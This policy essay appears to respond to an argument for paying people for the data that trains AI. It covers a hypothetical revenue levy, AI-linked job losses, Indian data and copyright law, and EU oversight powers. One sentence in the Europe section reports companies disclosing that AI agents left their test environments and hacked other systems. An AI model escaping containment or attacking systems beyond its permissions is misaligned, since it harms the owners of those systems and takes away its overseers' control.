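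Another objection is that a blogger loses nothing when a company trains on her post, because she still has it. Songwriters also keep their songs when others use them, yet they collect royalties. A company can charge rent only on data it keeps from others, so Google may earn some from its private search records but should earn very little from text on the open web. Sampath says only that these services "often border on" rent-seeking, and that qualified charge is defensible for some of them.

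### A hypothetical levy

If, for illustration, governments agreed to take 5% of Anthropic's revenue on behalf of the people whose data trained its models, they would raise $850 million from the $17 billion it earned in the third quarter of 2026. Shared equally among a billion people, that is 85 cents each, or $3.40 a year at the same rate. The same levy on the roughly $491 billion that Alphabet and Meta earned from advertising in 2025 would raise about $25 a person.

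Alaska does something similar with real oil, investing part of its oil income in a permanent fund that pays every eligible resident the same dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. But Alaska has a lot of oil and only about 600,000 people to share the dividend. With a dividend of 85 cents each, the cost of finding and paying a billion people could use up much of the money. Paying people by contribution would be fairer in principle to a prolific Wikipedia editor, but nobody can reliably measure what one person's writing added to a model.

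The $850 million raised by one quarter's levy would achieve more as a single fund. That is more than two-thirds of the roughly $1.2 billion (about ₹10,372 crore) India approved for its national AI programme over five years, though India could not expect to receive the whole sum. A fund could pay for public compute or retraining. Its drawback is that officials would decide what people need, whereas people could spend a cash payment as they liked. When that payment is only 85 cents a quarter, the fund is the better choice. If AI revenue grew twentyfold, the annual payment would be $68, and a poor household might reasonably prefer the cash.

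Sampath asks for a share of the profits, which neither version offers. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter, so a levy on profit would have raised nothing. A levy on revenue would have raised money, but the company could pass it on in higher prices, in which case some of the people receiving the 85 cents would be paying it.

### The jobs he expected to disappear

Sampath's second concern is labour protection. He forecast that AI would eliminate "thousands of skilled jobs" in services, such as those of paralegals, sales executives, drivers and radiologists. In the 20th century, new service jobs made up for the factory jobs lost to automation, but he expected no new sector to make up for the service jobs lost to AI.

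"Thousands" was a cautious estimate. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Some of those companies may have preferred to blame AI rather than poor sales, and the count leaves out people who were never hired.

Young people seem to be the most affected, though the studies disagree. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount.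 Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had fallen even in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains part of the drop.

Radiologists were a poor example. Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training posts, although hundreds of AI products for reading scans were already on the market. As for a new sector, Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend, but few paralegals can move into those jobs, and many of the jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

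Sampath does not say how to protect workers. He mentions, without endorsing the idea, that Elon Musk advocates a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Paying people for their data would do little for workers who lose their jobs, because it would spread a small sum over all users while job losses fall on a few people.

### Selling data or governing it

Sampath conflates two remedies, though either could be adopted without the other. One is to make companies pay for data. The other is political control, in which citizens decide through public institutions how companies and governments use data and AI. A company could pay fairly for photographs of people's faces and then use them to build a surveillance system, and a parliament could ban that system without paying anyone.

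Jones and Tonetti's model supports letting people sell their data. In it, consumers who own their data sell it to many companies at once, so more firms can use it than if the first collector hoarded it, and the outcome is close to the best possible. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues reached a less favourable result in *Too Much Data* (2022), because one person's data also reveals things about people like her. If her neighbours have already sold theirs, a company can guess most of what it wants to know about her, so her data fetches little and she may as well sell. Prices end up too low and people give up too much privacy.

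Selling data also favours buyers with money, as the licensing deals for web text already do, so a rule that Sampath wants as a check on the Big Five might protect them from competition. A levy in proportion to revenue would avoid some of this, but the companies would still decide what to build. Deccan Herald's *India's AI crossroads* describes the issue well as "not ownership alone, but regulatory leverage".

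Sampath does not name an institution that would exercise this leverage, but laws and proposals from India and Europe since 2018 give some idea of what one could look like.

### What India has chosen

India's data protection law is based on consent and gives people no right to be paid for their data. Under India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), people can see, correct and erase their data, complain about its use, and name someone to exercise these rights after their death. Fines go to the government's general account. When the relevant section takes effect, the Act will also abolish an older rule that let people claim compensation from companies that were careless with sensitive data.

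The consent rules give people some control. If a medical app asks for a patient's contact list, which it does not need to treat her, her consent does not cover the list even if she clicks "yes". But the Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, such as the views a woman blogs on social media, which is the Act's own example. This exclusion goes further than similar provisions elsewhere and could make it easier to train AI on scraped data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*. The Law School Policy Review (2026) finds that the rules issued in 2025 do little to narrow it. In August 2025 an internet trade association sought a further exemption for AI firms, complaining that companies could not check whether the person concerned had chosen to share each public item, as Business Today reported in *IAMAI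 seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025).

Most of the law is not yet in force, and its main duties and penalties begin on 13 May 2027. In November 2026 the government opened registration for consent managers, as Rijo reported in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026). These are licensed companies that let a person give and withdraw permissions for many apps in one place. Because they owe their duties to the individual, they are the closest thing in Indian law to an agent for users, but they handle permissions and do not bargain on their behalf. Applications go to the Data Protection Board, which had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

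India has come closer to Sampath's payment regime in copyright. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, in return for royalties set by law (LiveLaw, *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Developers would pay only once they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025). Mondaq's *Mandatory blanket licence for AI training* notes that owners could not opt out, so the plan would pay them without giving them control. It would mostly benefit publishers, musicians and authors, since a list of someone's searches and clicks is not a copyrighted work.

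The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, on 24 July, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI while the court hears a suit by the news agency ANI over the company's training on its articles. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports the judge's preliminary view that the training counts as fair dealing, a use that needs no permission. The judge thought developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. This objection is strong against millions of separate sales but much weaker against a blanket licence, which needs a single payment.

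Both sides have appealed. ANI argues that Indian law allows only fair dealing, not the broader American "fair use", according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI's appeal, due to be heard on 5 December, asks the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). If OpenAI wins, India could still tax what foreign companies earn from Indian customers. It introduced a 6% levy on online advertising in 2016 but dropped it in April 2025 while trying to ease trade tensions with the United States. A country acting alone may have the legal power to make companies pay but find that using it would do too much harm to its trade relations.

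India has preferred to issue advice on AI itself rather than pass a law. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rely on voluntary measures and plan for an AI Governance Group, an expert committee and a safety institute. Amal Mohanty, one of the lead authors, told DW that the approach "favors self-regulation", in which companies set and enforce their own limits. Lokmat Times reported that the technology trade body Nasscom was pleased that the guidelines included its recommendations. Sinha's *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing* concludes that the guidelines "do not achieve much".

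### Europe's powers and the companies' promises

The European Union has gone furthest towards enforceable political control of AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Providers must also publish a summary of the data used to train their models. These rules give a public body a say over what companies may release, but users receive no payment under them.

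The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. The plan follows disclosures by both companies that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing.

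Sampath does not discuss self-regulation, which would reduce the need for political control if it worked well. Its record is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited this decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

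OpenAI deserves credit for holding back a finished product in a fierce race when no regulator had ordered it to. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed it by weeks and it kept its place in the market. Anthropic's withdrawal is easier to defend than it sounds, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But that defence is also the best argument for public rules, which can make every company stop at once. Both cases concern safety, and a company that is scrupulous about dangerous models may still have no reason to share its income with the people whose data it used.

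### When the state is the one in control

Giving the state control may only shift the power that worries Sampath from companies to the government. Under *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023), India's central government can exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. People whose data an exempt agency holds have no right to notice and cannot complain to the Data Protection Board. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) calls this a "regulatory vacuum".

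The Board may be a weak check in any case. Surya (2023), in *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, warned that members with two-year terms who hope for reappointment may hesitate to rule against the government that appoints them. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, also doubts the Board's independence. A public fund would add a conflict of interest, since a government funded partly by a data levy would earn more when companies collect more data.

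Sampath wants citizens, not ministers, to control data and AI, and his suspicion of Aadhaar shows that he does not trust the state with data just because it is a public body. But citizens can act only through institutions, so they need ones that can refuse both the government and the companies. India's Supreme Court did this in 2018 when it limited the use of Aadhaar, but the regulator that should do it day to day still has no members.
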